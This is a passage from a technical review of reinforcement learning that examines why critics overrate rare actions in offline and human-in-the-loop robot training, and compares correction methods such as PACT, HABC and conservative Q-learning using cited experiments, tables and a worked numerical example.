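The weight ω rises from 0.05 at the start of the stretch to 1 at its end, because later steps are more likely to have caused the takeover. PACT also adds a term to the actor's loss that pulls the actor towards the human's first corrective action and pushes it away from the action the human overrode.

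The table gives the success rates and the critic bias, which is Q(s,a) minus the recorded Monte Carlo return, averaged over the flagged stretches.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, PACT | Critic bias, HIL-SERL | Critic bias, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing | 85.0% | 95.0% | +0.029 | −0.042 |
| Insertion | 73.0% | 90.0% | +0.114 | −0.061 |
| Picking | 67.0% | 95.0% | +0.019 | −0.107 |
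| Picking and placing | 55.0% | 70.0% | +0.054 | −0.146 |
| Assembly | 10.0% | 62.5% | +0.060 | −0.152 |

Average success rose from 58.0% to 82.5%. The share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%, and average training time from 80.7 to 63.0 minutes. The experiments do not show how much of the gain in success came from removing undeserved credit.

The bias figures cannot show whether mistakes earned credit for later recoveries, because the recorded return already includes the operator's recovery. A critic that passed the recovery's credit back perfectly would have a bias of zero. HIL-SERL's bias is positive, so its values exceeded even the return that included the operator's help. Something else must have raised them, such as selection of high estimates or borrowed values. PACT's bias is negative on every task and larger in size than HIL-SERL's on four of the five. Its values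 may still be closer to what the robot could earn alone, since Q and the Monte Carlo return can describe different policies, in which case a gap between them need not be an error.

The penalty also misses some undeserved credit, because PACT lowers targets only when the critic prefers the action that the human overrode. Suppose the critic rates the repair at B at 9 and pressing on at 8.9, because the network has generalized the value of one to the other. The target for R is then about 8.0, far above its true value of 4.5, but D is zero because the human's action already ranks higher, so the target doesn't change. When the penalty does apply, it treats the human's choice as the better one, which Teegavarapu and colleagues found to be true for little more than half of the corrections in some sets.

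An ablation on the insertion task removed each part of the method in turn. After 30 minutes, full PACT succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 60% without the critic's correction and 80% without the extra actor loss. The critic's correction therefore contributed more, at least on this task. However, removing it also removes the detection of poor stretches, and there is no 30-minute figure for a version with neither part.

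These findings are about recorded actions, but it isn't clear that those actions were rare. Operators controlled nearly half of all steps under HIL-SERL, so mistakes and rescues were common. The data also grew during training, unlike a fixed offline log.

### A bonus that leaks backwards

Teegavarapu and colleagues isolated how credit passes between steps more directly. They gave the robot a bonus for every step under human control, to draw it towards places where people had steered it, and compared two ways of training on that bonus. The first used a single critic that included the bonus in its own bootstrapped targets. The second, their method Q-OIL, uses two critics. One is trained only on the task reward and supplies the next-step value for both. The other adds the bonus for the current step and guides the actor.

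On a 20 × 20 grid with a noisy expert who sometimes intervened, the single critic spread the bonus to every visited cell, and the resulting policy got stuck before the goal. The two-critic version learned values that rose steadily towards the goal. In simulated robot tasks, the two-critic version's success held steady as the bonus grew from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single critic's success fell.

In the two-action example, ten human steps after R with a bonus of 0.5 each would add 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰), or about 2.9, to a single critic's value for R, raising it from 8.1 to 11.0, well above C. With two critics, R gets none of the bonus, but its value is still 8.1 if the task critic values B at the operator's 9. The experiment shows that bootstrapping carries reward back to the actions that caused a takeover and that this can ruin a policy, but not that it carries back enough ordinary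 task reward to do the same.

### Labelling only the robot's own steps

Another way to prevent undeserved credit is to withhold it when labelling the data, which requires a log of who was in control. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends logging autonomous, human and resumed stretches separately, and recording both the action the robot proposed and the one it executed. By its standard, an episode with a human takeover counts as assisted even if the robot finishes the task alone.

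*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang et al., 2026) uses records of human takeovers to decide which steps are labeled with the episode's outcome. In a fully autonomous episode, every step gets the label. In an episode with takeovers, only the robot's steps after the last takeover get it, because the robot's earlier steps led to a takeover and the human chose the steps during one. The method, HABC, trains one output of the critic on these labels to predict the chance of success. A second output predicts the number of steps remaining until success and also learns from successful stretches of human control.

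HABC was tested on three two-armed tasks: putting a marker in a pencil pouch and zipping it, standing up a paper bag and inserting a bottle, and filling a snack bag and closing its drawstring. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations succeeded 36%, 44% and 12% of the time. With the same amount of online data as the other methods, HABC reached 60%, 78% and 22%, the best result on each task, and further rounds of training raised its success rates to 92%, 88% and 38%. No comparison changes the labelling rule alone, because the closest competing method without the rule also differed from HABC in using a single critic and a hard cut-off on advantages.

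The rule can bias the success rate at B upward. Suppose the robot reaches B ten times and, without help, would recover four times and fail six times. If the operator rescues three of the six failures, the remaining labels at B show four successes and three failures, a success rate of 57% when the true rate is 40%. Fang and colleagues had operators complete about half of the failing episodes, so this bias is plausible in their data. If the operator took over on every visit, B would have no outcome labels, and the critic would have to extrapolate B's value from other states.

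*ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, assigns a bad outcome to the steps before a rescue. The penalty is 1 for each ordinary step and 500 for a failure. When an operator takes over, the same 500 is applied once they have adjusted to the robot's posture and begin to make steady progress. Everything before that moment, including the operator's hesitant first moves, is therefore penalized as if it had led to a failure. In the two-action example, a penalty of 4 on arrival at B would bring R back to 4.5. A larger penalty would make R look worse than it is, and the right size can't be determined from a log of rescued visits.

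### Giving the recovery more credit

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, argue the opposite about HIL-SERL, that its bootstrapped targets, which use the current actor's next action, give human takeovers too little credit. Their critic instead regresses on the recorded Monte Carlo return of short action sequences, so a mistake in a rescued episode receives the full discounted value of the rescue. The actor then imitates either its own action or a logged one, whichever the critic rates higher.

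This method reached 99% success in 30 minutes on a real robot picking up a USB plug and inserting it, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. On a simulated peg-insertion task, this method took 0.32 hours and HIL-SERL took 3.19. A robot can evidently learn quickly even when mistakes get full credit for the recoveries that follow. But Wang and Wang changed the critic, the actor's update and the length of the action sequences together, and they list a comparison of the two kinds of critic as planned work. Their results also suggest that HIL-SERL needs hours to do well, whereas Liu and colleagues' runs of it averaged 81 minutes.

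In a third robot study, *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that values were too low early in training, though they accept that a later rescue can raise the value of earlier mistakes. For each takeover, their method takes up to ten of the robot's preceding actions and ranks them lower than a reference action learned from successful human data. It also sets a minimum value for the reference action and assigns a failure value to states that an operator marks as beyond recovery. Without these three measures, the success rate on a cable-routing task fell from 95.0% to 46.7%.

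However, the critic without these measures mostly underestimated returns. After about five minutes of training, Luo and colleagues compared the critics' values with the recorded returns along one successful autonomous run. The average difference was 0.648 without the measures and 0.136 with them, and the larger error came from undervaluing the steps far from the goal. Bootstrapping moves a final reward back gradually, so early in training a critic may not yet have passed credit for the rescue back to the mistake.

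### Episodes that run out of time

A mistake can also get too little credit. Many robot episodes stop at a time limit, and Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* that offline data does not distinguish a robot that had failed from one that would have succeeded with more time. If every visit to B reached the time limit and was logged as a failure worth 0, Q(S,R) would be 0 and R's advantage would be −8.91, twice its true value.

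Their remedy first estimates values from successful episodes only, then applies those values to similar states in episodes that timed out. A dropped bowl therefore no longer counts as a failure if the robot has picked up dropped bowls in other episodes. The researchers tested this on two simulated tasks, moving a bowl and fitting a square nut over a peg, and on towel folding with a real robot arm operated by a person. Half of the episodes in each dataset had timed out.

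The method was better than four alternatives at recognising that success was within reach. On towel folding, where the operator fumbled and recovered often, it scored more than twice as high as the next best method. It was slightly worse at recognising episodes that never succeeded, because some hopeless states resembled promising ones. The gain was smaller on the nut task, where the robot never recovered from a drop.

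The same transfer of credit would be a mistake if an operator had made the recoveries in the successful episodes. A critic would then assign values to timed-out visits to B based on what the operator achieved there, and R would gain value even from episodes in which no operator intervened.

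## Where the explanations disagree, and what experiments show

Selected noise, missing data, shared weights and undeserved credit can all raise the estimate for R, so we cannot identify the cause from an inflated value alone. The explanations differ in which changes to training would remove the error. The table gives their predictions for four changes that experimenters have tried.

| Cause | Stop seeking high estimates | Add more data of the same kind | Let the actor act | Use a table instead of a network |
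|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected noise | Removes it | Shrinks it steadily | Removes it | No effect |
| Missing data | Removes it from recorded actions | Helps only if people sometimes take the missing action | Removes it | Depends on the table's starting values |
| Shared weights | Stops runaway growth but not borrowing | No effect | Helps, by adding records of rare actions | Removes it |
| Undeserved credit | No effect | No effect | No effect while the operator keeps stepping in | No effect |

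### Does inflation need a step that seeks high estimates?

One-step methods train a critic on recorded next actions, so it learns the value of the behaviour policy, and then improve the policy against that critic once. In the log where everyone at B chose D, worth 5, the critic estimated 12 for the untried action E. A one-step critic never trains on that estimate, so it values R at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. A second round that evaluated the improved policy, which takes E at B, would raise the estimate for R to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8.

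*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compares three schedules for evaluating and improving a policy, using the same code and the same kind of penalty for leaving the behaviour policy. The one-step version stops after one improvement. The multi-step version evaluates the new policy, improves it again and repeats, finishing each stage before starting the next. The iterative version alternates single gradient steps on the critic and the actor, like the basic actor-critic loop. The scores come from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and are scaled so that an expert gets about 100.

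| Log | Robot | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-trained policy | Running | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Half-trained policy | Walking | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Half-trained policy | Hopping | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| Half-trained and expert | Running | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Half-trained and expert | Walking | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Half-trained and expert | Hopping | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
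| Random actions | Running | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Random actions | Walking | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Random actions | Hopping | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

One improvement step worked best on every log from a half-trained policy, and repeating the step helped mainly on random data. The iterative version's performance often rose at first and then crashed. A strong penalty prevented the crash but made the three versions perform about equally well.

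Better scores do not prove that the critic was less inflated, so the group measured inflation on the half-trained running log. They took 1,000 recorded state-action pairs, ran each saved policy three times from every pair, and compared the returns with the critic's estimates. The iterative algorithm's own critic overestimated the returns. They then trained new critics from scratch for the same policies, using fresh data from the same behaviour policy. These critics did not have the same upward bias, although their squared error grew as the policy moved away from the data.

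So the bias arose because the actor had adapted to the errors of one particular critic. The control does not identify those errors, because the bias would disappear whether they came from selected noise or missing data. A fresh log would contain new lucky and unlucky records of R, and a fresh network would make a new guess for E, as likely to be too low as too high. All 1,000 pairs came from the log, but the group did not separate the rare ones from the common ones.

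A method that stops after one step can miss improvements. Suppose one of the ten people who reached B had tried a third action there and earned 15. The average at B would be 6, and a one-step critic would value R at 5.4. A method that plans to repeat the best recorded action at B would value R at 13.5 and choose it over C. The one-step method misses a large improvement if that action usually earns 15, but if the 15 was luck, the other method makes the mistake described in the first explanation. The risk of missing improvements fits the results on random data, where the log covers many actions and there is more to gain from combining them. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and half-trained trajectories, the one-step method pulled ahead with surprisingly little half-trained data.

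Goo and Niekum's *You Only Evaluate Once* (2021) also evaluates the policy only once, and its method matched or beat more complex algorithms on part of D4RL. They regard it as a baseline that iterative methods should beat to justify the instability of the extra rounds.

Gulcehre and colleagues compared a one-step method, behaviour value estimation, with double Q-learning on Atari games. They ran the learned policies to measure their true returns. Double Q-learning severely overestimated these returns, and the overestimation grew as they trained on smaller fractions of the logged data. The one-step method greatly reduced the overestimation at every dataset size. Their error measure squares the difference when the estimate exceeds the true return and counts it as zero otherwise, so it cannot detect whether the one-step critic underestimated.

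They conclude that extrapolation causes more of the error than the maximum does, since double Q-learning should correct for the maximum. But double Q-learning may not have removed the noise that the maximum selects, which weakens this evidence. The usual deep version takes its two estimates from the current and lagged copies of one network, and in the 2018 actor-critic experiments such copies were too similar to help much.

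On the full logs, the two methods earned similar scores. Adding a further penalty that trains the critic to rank recorded actions above the others in successful episodes improved both methods more than switching to one-step learning did. When the policy acts, a one-step critic still has to rank every action, including those its training never constrained.

An experiment by Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney shows how wrong that last ranking can be. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), they trained an agent on Atari games, froze it, and had it keep playing to generate data. They then trained a copy with the same weights on that data. In one version the copy learned by SARSA, which uses the recorded next actions. In another it learned by regression on Monte Carlo returns, without a maximum or bootstrapping. The regression error fell as expected, but the copy's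 play collapsed. A copy that started from fresh weights never played better than chance.

This experiment is relevant to rare actions as well as unseen ones. The frozen agent usually took its preferred action but occasionally took a random one. If it did so 1% of the time in a game with 18 actions, each other action would make up about 0.06% of the records. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the collapse to errors on these infrequent actions, some of whose values the copy overestimated. The supply of data was unlimited, so sampling noise alone is a poor explanation for the collapse.

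Searching for high estimates during training therefore seems necessary for large, growing inflation, but not for a wrong ranking. Consistent with this, *DR3* found that a critic that used recorded next actions stayed stable, while one that sampled them did not. None of these experiments tests undeserved credit, because the logs contain no rescues. A one-step method should not reduce that error, because the recorded next action at B is the operator's.

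### Does more data of the same kind cure it?

Suppose the log in the two-action example grew from 1,000 decisions to 10,000. R would have 100 records, and sampling noise would shrink to about a third of its size. Gaps in the data would close more slowly. If people at B depart from their usual action 1% of the time, there is still a 37% chance that none of the 100 visits shows another action. If they never depart from it, a longer log won't help. With shared weights, R would still contribute 1% of the loss, so a penalty that left its estimate at 6.7 would still leave it there. The value of a rescued mistake would also stay at 8.1.

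Kumar and colleagues ran this test in their 2019 paper on bootstrapping error. They trained soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for online learning, on an expert's log for a running robot and varied the number of transitions. The policies earned negative returns, while the critic's estimates were so large that the paper plots them on a logarithmic scale. Adding transitions did not close the gap between the estimates and the returns. Error from noise alone would have faded with more data, so the result counts against that explanation, but the problem would persist under any of the other three. The test used only one robot and one algorithm. It also mostly concerns unseen actions rather than rare ones, because an expert's log contains few examples of poor choices.

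The frozen Atari agents allow a stronger test, because one agent can generate data indefinitely. Ostrovski and colleagues compared unlimited data from a frozen agent with a fixed store of that agent's last million transitions, which came from the many slightly different policies it had followed while learning. Play collapsed with both, but more slowly with the fixed store, so the variety of the data mattered more than the amount.

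They also let the frozen agent resume learning for a million steps, reset it to its earlier weights, and repeated this cycle, so that the stream was both endless and varied. This stream gave better results than the stream from one policy, but the results were not clearly different from those with the fixed store.

Two further comparisons show which kind of variety matters:

- When the agent that generated the data took random actions more often, the agent that learned from it came closer to its performance.
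- When the game itself sometimes ignored the chosen action and repeated the last one, there was no substantial effect. This kind of randomness changes what happens but does not add records of actions that the agent would not choose.

Gulcehre and colleagues found the same pattern in a three-dimensional navigation task. They compared logs from a trained agent with logs in which a quarter of its actions were random. Offline methods did as well or better on the noisier data, while plain imitation did worse. In Fujimoto and colleagues' paper on extrapolation error, 5,000 random steps were enough for DDPG to learn to swing up a pendulum and to reach with a two-jointed arm. DDPG failed on a million transitions from an expert controlling a hopping robot. The pendulum and arm tasks are much smaller, so the comparison does not show how much the variety of the random data contributed.

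Double Q-learning overestimated less on larger Atari logs, which seems to contradict the running-robot test. The results probably differ because extra data helps in proportion to the new decisions it contains. The Atari logs come from an agent's whole training run, so a larger sample includes more actions in more situations. An expert's log mostly repeats the same actions.

If the third explanation is right and R's error shrinks slowly because R has few records, extra updates on the same data should eventually remove the error. Ostrovski and colleagues gave the learner more updates for each new batch of data, and the learner performed worse. Slow fitting may still affect rare actions, but in these games something else outweighed it.

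### Is the fault in the data or in the inability to act?

If an offline agent's problem is that it cannot try the actions it overrates, two agents could train on identical data and only the one that chose the actions would learn.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested this on a hopping robot with three datasets. For each dataset, they trained a new DDPG agent without letting it act in the environment, using five random seeds. They estimated the true values by starting from 100 recorded state-action pairs and following the agent's current policy to the end of the episode.

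| Experiment | Data for the offline agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | All million transitions from another agent's training, with large random noise on its actions | Unstable values and poor performance |
| Concurrent | The same transitions as a second agent, at the same time as that agent collected them | Large gap in performance in every trial, with diverging values only for the offline agent |
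| Imitation | A million transitions from a trained expert | Quickly took non-expert actions, and its values diverged |

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and stored data, yet only the agent that had collected the data had stable values. Because the actions were continuous, the offline agent's choices were almost never in the log, though many may have been close to logged actions.

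Ostrovski and colleagues call this arrangement tandem learning. An active and a passive agent start from different random weights and train on the same batches in the same order, but only the active agent interacts with the environment. They compare it with a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals saw the same scenes but only the one that controlled the movement developed normal vision.

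Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions were less closely related. After 100 million steps, they gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of states, on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated the values of some actions, and the error grew during training.

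The passive agent failed in many games where it showed no strong overestimation. In a further test, both agents trained on the same targets, computed from the active agent's network. The passive agent no longer overestimated relative to the active one, but it still failed in all but the easiest games. Overestimation that feeds back through the targets therefore made the failure worse but did not create it. An agent can also fail because it ranks a few rare actions too high while its average values look normal.

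The data in these experiments contains corrections for the active agent's mistakes, because when that agent overrated an action, it took the action and recorded what followed. The passive agent overrates different actions, and the log has few records of those. Starting with the same weights does not solve the problem either, since the frozen agents' copies did so and their play still collapsed. As a copy changes, it needs records of the actions it has come to prefer.

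The gap narrowed substantially when 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and a half-and-half mixture closed it. The two-action example shows why a small share can be enough. Suppose the actor always takes R at S, and 10% of the records at S come from its own decisions. The share of R at S rises from 1% to 10.9%. At B, where the actor takes E, about 92% of the records now show what E really yields. The estimate for E falls to 5, and the target for R returns to 4.5.

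However, acting does not always correct a critic. *DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) argues that corrective feedback, where an agent gathers data on its own mistakes, works reliably when the label for an action is its true value, but not when the label contains the critic's estimate for the next state. If the estimate for E is wrong, taking R more often will not correct R's value until the estimate for E improves.

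One set of experiments used small environments where the true values could be calculated. The learner received every transition, and only the weight on each one varied. In a one-step problem with true rewards as labels, the critic's error fell at the states the policy visited. With bootstrapped targets, the error increased for long periods at the states the policy visited more. On some problems the error fell quickly at first and then settled well above zero, even though the network was large enough to represent the correct values.

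Their smallest example is a tree with seven states, two actions in each state and rewards only at the four leaves. The critic's errors start at the leaves and spread towards the root. An agent that picks both actions equally often visits the root in every episode and any given leaf in a quarter of them, so the critic trains most on the states whose targets are wrong. The network also represents several states similarly, so fitting one to a bad target can spoil a correct estimate for another. Training from the leaves upwards avoids both problems and finishes in a few rounds.

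The paper proves that this can be very slow. For a family of problems with 2^H states, the number of full updates Q-learning needs grows at least in proportion to γ^(−H), which at γ = 0.9 is about 8 for H = 20 and 194 for H = 50. The result holds even when the network's features can represent the true values almost perfectly.

DisCor estimates how wrong each target is likely to be and gives less weight to transitions with unreliable targets. On a set of robot manipulation tasks, its final success rate was 50% higher than that of soft actor-critic. These experiments used online learning, where the states that caused the errors were visited, but rarely. A concentrated log has the same imbalance in a more extreme form, with ten records for B, where the error begins, and a thousand for S.

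An operator who keeps rescuing the robot also prevents correction, which is why PACT lowers its targets even though its robots practise online.

### Does it need a neural network?

Choosing actions by noisy value estimates can cause overestimation even without a neural network. Brandfonbrener and colleagues showed this in a grid world with one good state, worth a reward of 1, and many bad states whose rewards vary around −0.5 with a standard deviation of 1. The only errors came from estimating these rewards from 100 trajectories. A bad state that appears only once in the log has about a 7% chance of looking better than the good one. Over repeated rounds of improvement, the policy moved towards such states and the overestimates spread to their neighbours, so the policy after one round was often the best.

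A method can also overrate an unseen action without using a neural network, if it generalises across states. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with kernel-based reinforcement learning, which estimates an action's value by averaging its recorded outcomes in similar states. The example has two states and two actions, X and Y. Taking X in the first state earns 1 and leads to the second state. Taking Y in the second state earns nothing and leads back to the first. The log contains one record of each of these transitions, and both follow the optimal policy.

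Since each action has only one record, the method gives it the same value in both states. At γ = 0.9 these values are

Q(X) = 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.26

Q(Y) = 0.9/(1 − 0.9²) = 4.74

Both are correct where they appear in the log. But in the second state the method chooses X, which earns nothing there. It keeps taking X forever and collects only one reward, even though it learned from perfect data.

To find out what a neural network adds, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, built eight small environments with known true values, including grid worlds, a pendulum and a random graph. They could then remove one source of error at a time:

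- In the exact version, the network trains on every state-action pair, with the correct expected target for each.
- In the sampled version, it trains on a limited number of transitions.
- In the replay version, it trains on stored transitions from earlier policies, like a typical deep Q-learning agent.

With exact updates there is no sampling noise and no missing data, so any remaining error comes from the network and its targets. Values diverged in only 0.9% of the runs with networks. Small networks settled on worse solutions than large ones, and often on worse solutions than they could represent. One likely reason is that a bootstrapped critic must represent every intermediate set of values before the final one.

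The group then changed how much weight each state-action pair received in the loss. This tests rare actions more directly than most experiments do, because a pair with a low weight is rare but not unseen. A table with a separate number for each pair would fit them all exactly, whatever the weights. The networks earned lower returns when the weights were concentrated on a few pairs than when they were spread widely. Since the exact updates rule out the other explanations, the drop in performance must come from the networks' shared parameters.

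This does not establish that the networks overestimated the low-weight pairs. The group reported returns and the size of the errors, but not their direction, and borrowing can lower a rare action's value as easily as raise it. Once they brought back replay data and sampling error, wide weighting no longer clearly helped. With networks of 64 units per layer, weighting pairs by how often the current policy visited them gave a normalised return of 0.39, compared with 0.25 for uniform weights. More samples improved the results, and too many gradient steps on the same samples made them worse, so noise and overfitting still mattered.

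The tandem experiments also suggest that the network is part of the cause. Ostrovski and colleagues let the passive agent use the first few layers of the active agent's network and trained only the rest. The passive agent did better the more layers it shared, and it matched the active agent when only the last layer, which is linear, was trained. In the frozen-agent version, training only the last layer also prevented most of the collapse, while training any more than that was almost as bad as training the whole network.

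Linear critics are not necessarily safe. The borrowed layers had already learned from an agent that could act, so they benefited from its corrections. The two-state example, in which estimates grew without limit, is also linear, with a single weight. The effect of network size is unclear. In the main text, the gap is smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones, but the appendix reverses both findings.

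Another experiment trained the passive agent to imitate the active network's values for every action in each state, instead of training it the usual way. The gap shrank greatly, and in some games it disappeared. In ordinary training, each record labels only one action, and the network has to estimate the values of the others. In this experiment, rare actions had as many labels as common ones. The improvement suggests that missing labels for rare actions cause much of the failure.

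None of these experiments sorted the critic's error by how many records an action had. The tandem study compared usual and unusual actions only informally, and most of the robot measurements concern actions with no records. Researchers seem to have seldom measured the error on rare but recorded actions directly. An experimenter could do this in the environments that Fu and colleagues built, by giving an action 1, 10 or 1,000 records and comparing its estimated value with the known one. Whether each estimate was too high or too low would also help to separate selected noise from borrowing.

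### Is the critic the main problem?

If a policy does badly, the critic may not be at fault. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) separates three possible causes: a poor critic, a poor method of turning the critic into a policy (policy extraction), and a policy that makes mistakes in states it did not see during training.

They varied the amount of data for the critic and for the policy independently. If extra data for the critic hardly improves the score but extra data for the policy does, the critic is not the limit. They combined several ways of training a critic with three ways of extracting a policy:

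- Advantage-weighted regression is the exponentially weighted imitation from the first explanation.
- A constrained policy gradient follows the critic's slope towards higher values, with a penalty for leaving the recorded actions.
- Sampling draws several actions from a model that imitates the data and takes the one that the critic rates highest.

The table shows some of the scores, averaged over all amounts of data. Implicit Q-learning estimates the value of the best recorded actions, and contrastive learning estimates which states each action is likely to lead to.

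| Task | Critic | Weighted regression | Policy gradient | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze, with varying goals | Contrastive | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, one task | Implicit Q-learning | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Running robot, exploratory data | SARSA | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Hopping robot | Implicit Q-learning | 53 | 52 | 43 |

The policy gradient matched or outperformed weighted regression in 15 of 16 settings. The choice of extraction method often mattered more than the choice of critic. Park and colleagues also found that the policies were often close to the best possible on states like those in the data, and lost most of their performance in unfamiliar states. They recommend collecting data with wide coverage, even if the decisions in it are not very good.

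This is consistent with the evidence about inflation, because Park and colleagues chose critics that train without using the actor. That choice removes the loop responsible for the largest errors, so their finding applies once that loop is gone. The finding does mean that a low score is weak evidence of an inflated critic, including in many of the experiments above.

The extraction method also determines how much harm an inflated value does. Suppose the critic estimates R's value at 10.8, as in the first section. A policy gradient with no effective penalty would learn to always take R and would earn 4.5. Weighted regression at a temperature of 1 would take R about 5.8% of the time and earn 8.74, slightly less than the 8.955 that people earned.

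The same caution loses reward when R really is better. If R were worth 12 and the critic estimated this correctly, weighted regression at the same temperature would take R only 17% of the time and earn 9.5 instead of 12. The best method therefore depends on whether the critic is accurate on rare actions, which concentrated data leaves uncertain.

The 2026 paper *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* also examines extraction, using a chain of actors. The first actor is trained to stay close to the recorded actions, and each later one to stay close to the actor before it. Only the last one acts. The first actor supplies the next actions for the critic's targets, so those actions stay close to the data even though the final policy may move further from it.

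The experiments covered nine robot tasks and many settings of the overall horizon T, which controls how strongly the actors follow the critic. With small T, a single actor and a chain of four actors scored about the same (66.6 and 69.1). With T between 1.5 and 10, the single actor fell to 41.9 and the chain rose to 79.9. With T above 10, the single actor scored 19.3 and the chain scored 41.4.

Most of that gain seems to come from the critic. In the middle range, the chain beat the single actor by 38 points, but its last actor scored only 9.1 points more than its first. The first actor of four uses a quarter of the overall T, so it behaves like a single actor with a stronger penalty for leaving the data. Its next actions, which stay close to the recorded ones, probably kept the critic stable, although the paper did not measure the critics' accuracy.

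A second set of experiments used critics trained by implicit Q-learning, whose targets do not depend on the actor. On expert data for the hopping and running robots, at T = 1.5, a single actor trained by weighted regression kept its high scores, while an actor that followed the critic's slope failed. Park and colleagues usually found the opposite. The same T may have moved the policy by different amounts under the two methods, whereas Park and colleagues tuned each extraction method separately for every setting. But the failure is consistent with the flat critics that Kim and colleagues found on near-expert data, where the slope between actions was mostly error.

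## Ways to correct an inflated advantage

A cautious actor limits the harm from an inflated value but doesn't correct it. To correct it, researchers have added penalties to the critic's loss, combined several critics, changed the next-step value in the target, and altered the network or the sampling. Several of these changes also lower the estimated values of rare actions whose true value is high.

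### Penalties on actions the data rarely shows

Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a term that lowers the values of actions the actor favours and raises the values of recorded ones. In each state the critic minimises

α [Σₐ μ(a|s) Q(s,a) − Σₐ β(a|s) Q(s,a)] + ½ Σₐ β(a|s) (Q(s,a) − y)²

Here μ is the actor's probability for an action, β is the action's share of the data, y is the bootstrapped target and α sets the strength of the penalty. If the critic stores a separate number for each action, the loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to Q(s,a) is zero:

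αμ − αβ + β(Q − y) = 0

Dividing by β gives

Q(s,a) = y − α(μ/β − 1)

Suppose the actor takes C and R half the time each. The ratio μ/β is 50 for R, so R loses 49α. For C it is 0.505, so C gains about 0.5α. At α = 0.1, an inflated target of 10.8 for R becomes an estimate of 5.9, while C rises to 9.05, and the actor correctly returns to C. But if R were truly worth 12, the same penalty would cut its estimate to 7.1, and the actor would abandon the better action. The penalty is the same whether R's target is inflated or accurate, because it depends only on how often the actor and the data choose R. At this setting, R's target must exceed C's by more than 4.95 for R to stay ahead.

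A common version of the method makes μ proportional to exp(Q), so the penalty on R weakens as R's estimated value falls, but this has a limited effect. At α = 0.1, R's estimate is 0.9 below C's with a target of 10.8 and still 0.6 below with a correct target of 12.

A simpler form of the loss omits the term that raises the values of recorded actions. It subtracts αμ/β from every action's value, and Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, no learned value exceeds the true one. The full form guarantees only that the policy's average value is not too high, and they warn that it may overestimate common actions. Both forms give the same advantages at a single state, because the extra term raises every action's value by the same α.

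The penalty is most useful at B. Action E has no records there, so the squared error doesn't hold its value up, and the penalty pushes it down without limit. Once E falls below D, the actor chooses D and the target for R returns to 4.5. Conservative Q-learning therefore works well when missing data causes the inflated advantage. It addresses the other causes only by lowering the values of rare actions, so a mistake that is common in the data because operators often rescue it would keep its credit.

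In 2020, conservative Q-learning often earned two to five times the returns of earlier methods, but it did worse in later tests on poor data. *RankQ* applied it to a vision-language-action model that stacked cubes in 24% of its attempts. Offline training on 200 of those attempts lowered the success rate to 7.8%. The method also added computation, because each training step needed 20 extra critic evaluations to estimate the critic's average value over the actor's actions.

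### A floor and a threshold

Cal-QL, short for calibrated Q-learning, limits how far the penalty can lower Q-values. It replaces Q(s,a) in the first term with the larger of Q(s,a) and V_ref(s), the value of a reference policy. If the reference is the behaviour policy, the floor at S is 8.955. With the actor split evenly and α = 0.1, R settles at 8.955 whether its target is an inflated 10.8 or a correct 12. The floor still keeps a good action closer to its true value, which matters if the agent later goes online and has to undo the pessimism. In the cube-stacking test, however, Cal-QL did about as badly as the original, with 8.8% success after offline training.

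A threshold on data density can spare R altogether. Chae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, first train a flow model, a network that turns random noise into actions like those in the log and can also calculate how densely the log covers any given action. They call this density β̂ and multiply the penalty by

w(s,a) = max(0, 1 − β̂(a|s)/ε)

The penalty is zero for an action with density above ε and grows as the density falls towards zero. The estimate becomes y − (α/2) w μ/β, where the factor of ½ appears only because the squared error in the loss is written without one.

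The penalty on rare actions depends on ε. If ε is the lowest density of any recorded action in the log, R gets no penalty and keeps its target, while E is still penalized heavily. This corrects the error from missing data without penalizing a good rare action, but it doesn't correct for lucky records or rescued mistakes. Alternatively, ε can be set for each sampled record to the density of that record's action. At S this action is C 99% of the time, so w for R is usually 0.99 and R is penalized about as much as it would be under conservative Q-learning. Chae and colleagues use the first rule for maze tasks and the second for simulated walking robots, and their scores on some tasks depended on the choice.

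The argument for the method concerns data in which good actions are rare. A weak pull towards the data lets the actor drift to unseen actions that the critic overrates, while a strong pull makes it imitate the common, worse actions. If the critic penalises only unseen actions, the actor needs only a weak pull and can still favour the rare good ones. On 50 tasks from the OGBench benchmark, the method averaged 60.3, against 43.6 for a similar design without the penalty. On nine D4RL walking, running and hopping tasks, it scored 88.2, slightly below the best earlier method at 90.9. The method needs an extra model, which must trace each action through about ten steps to give a usable density.

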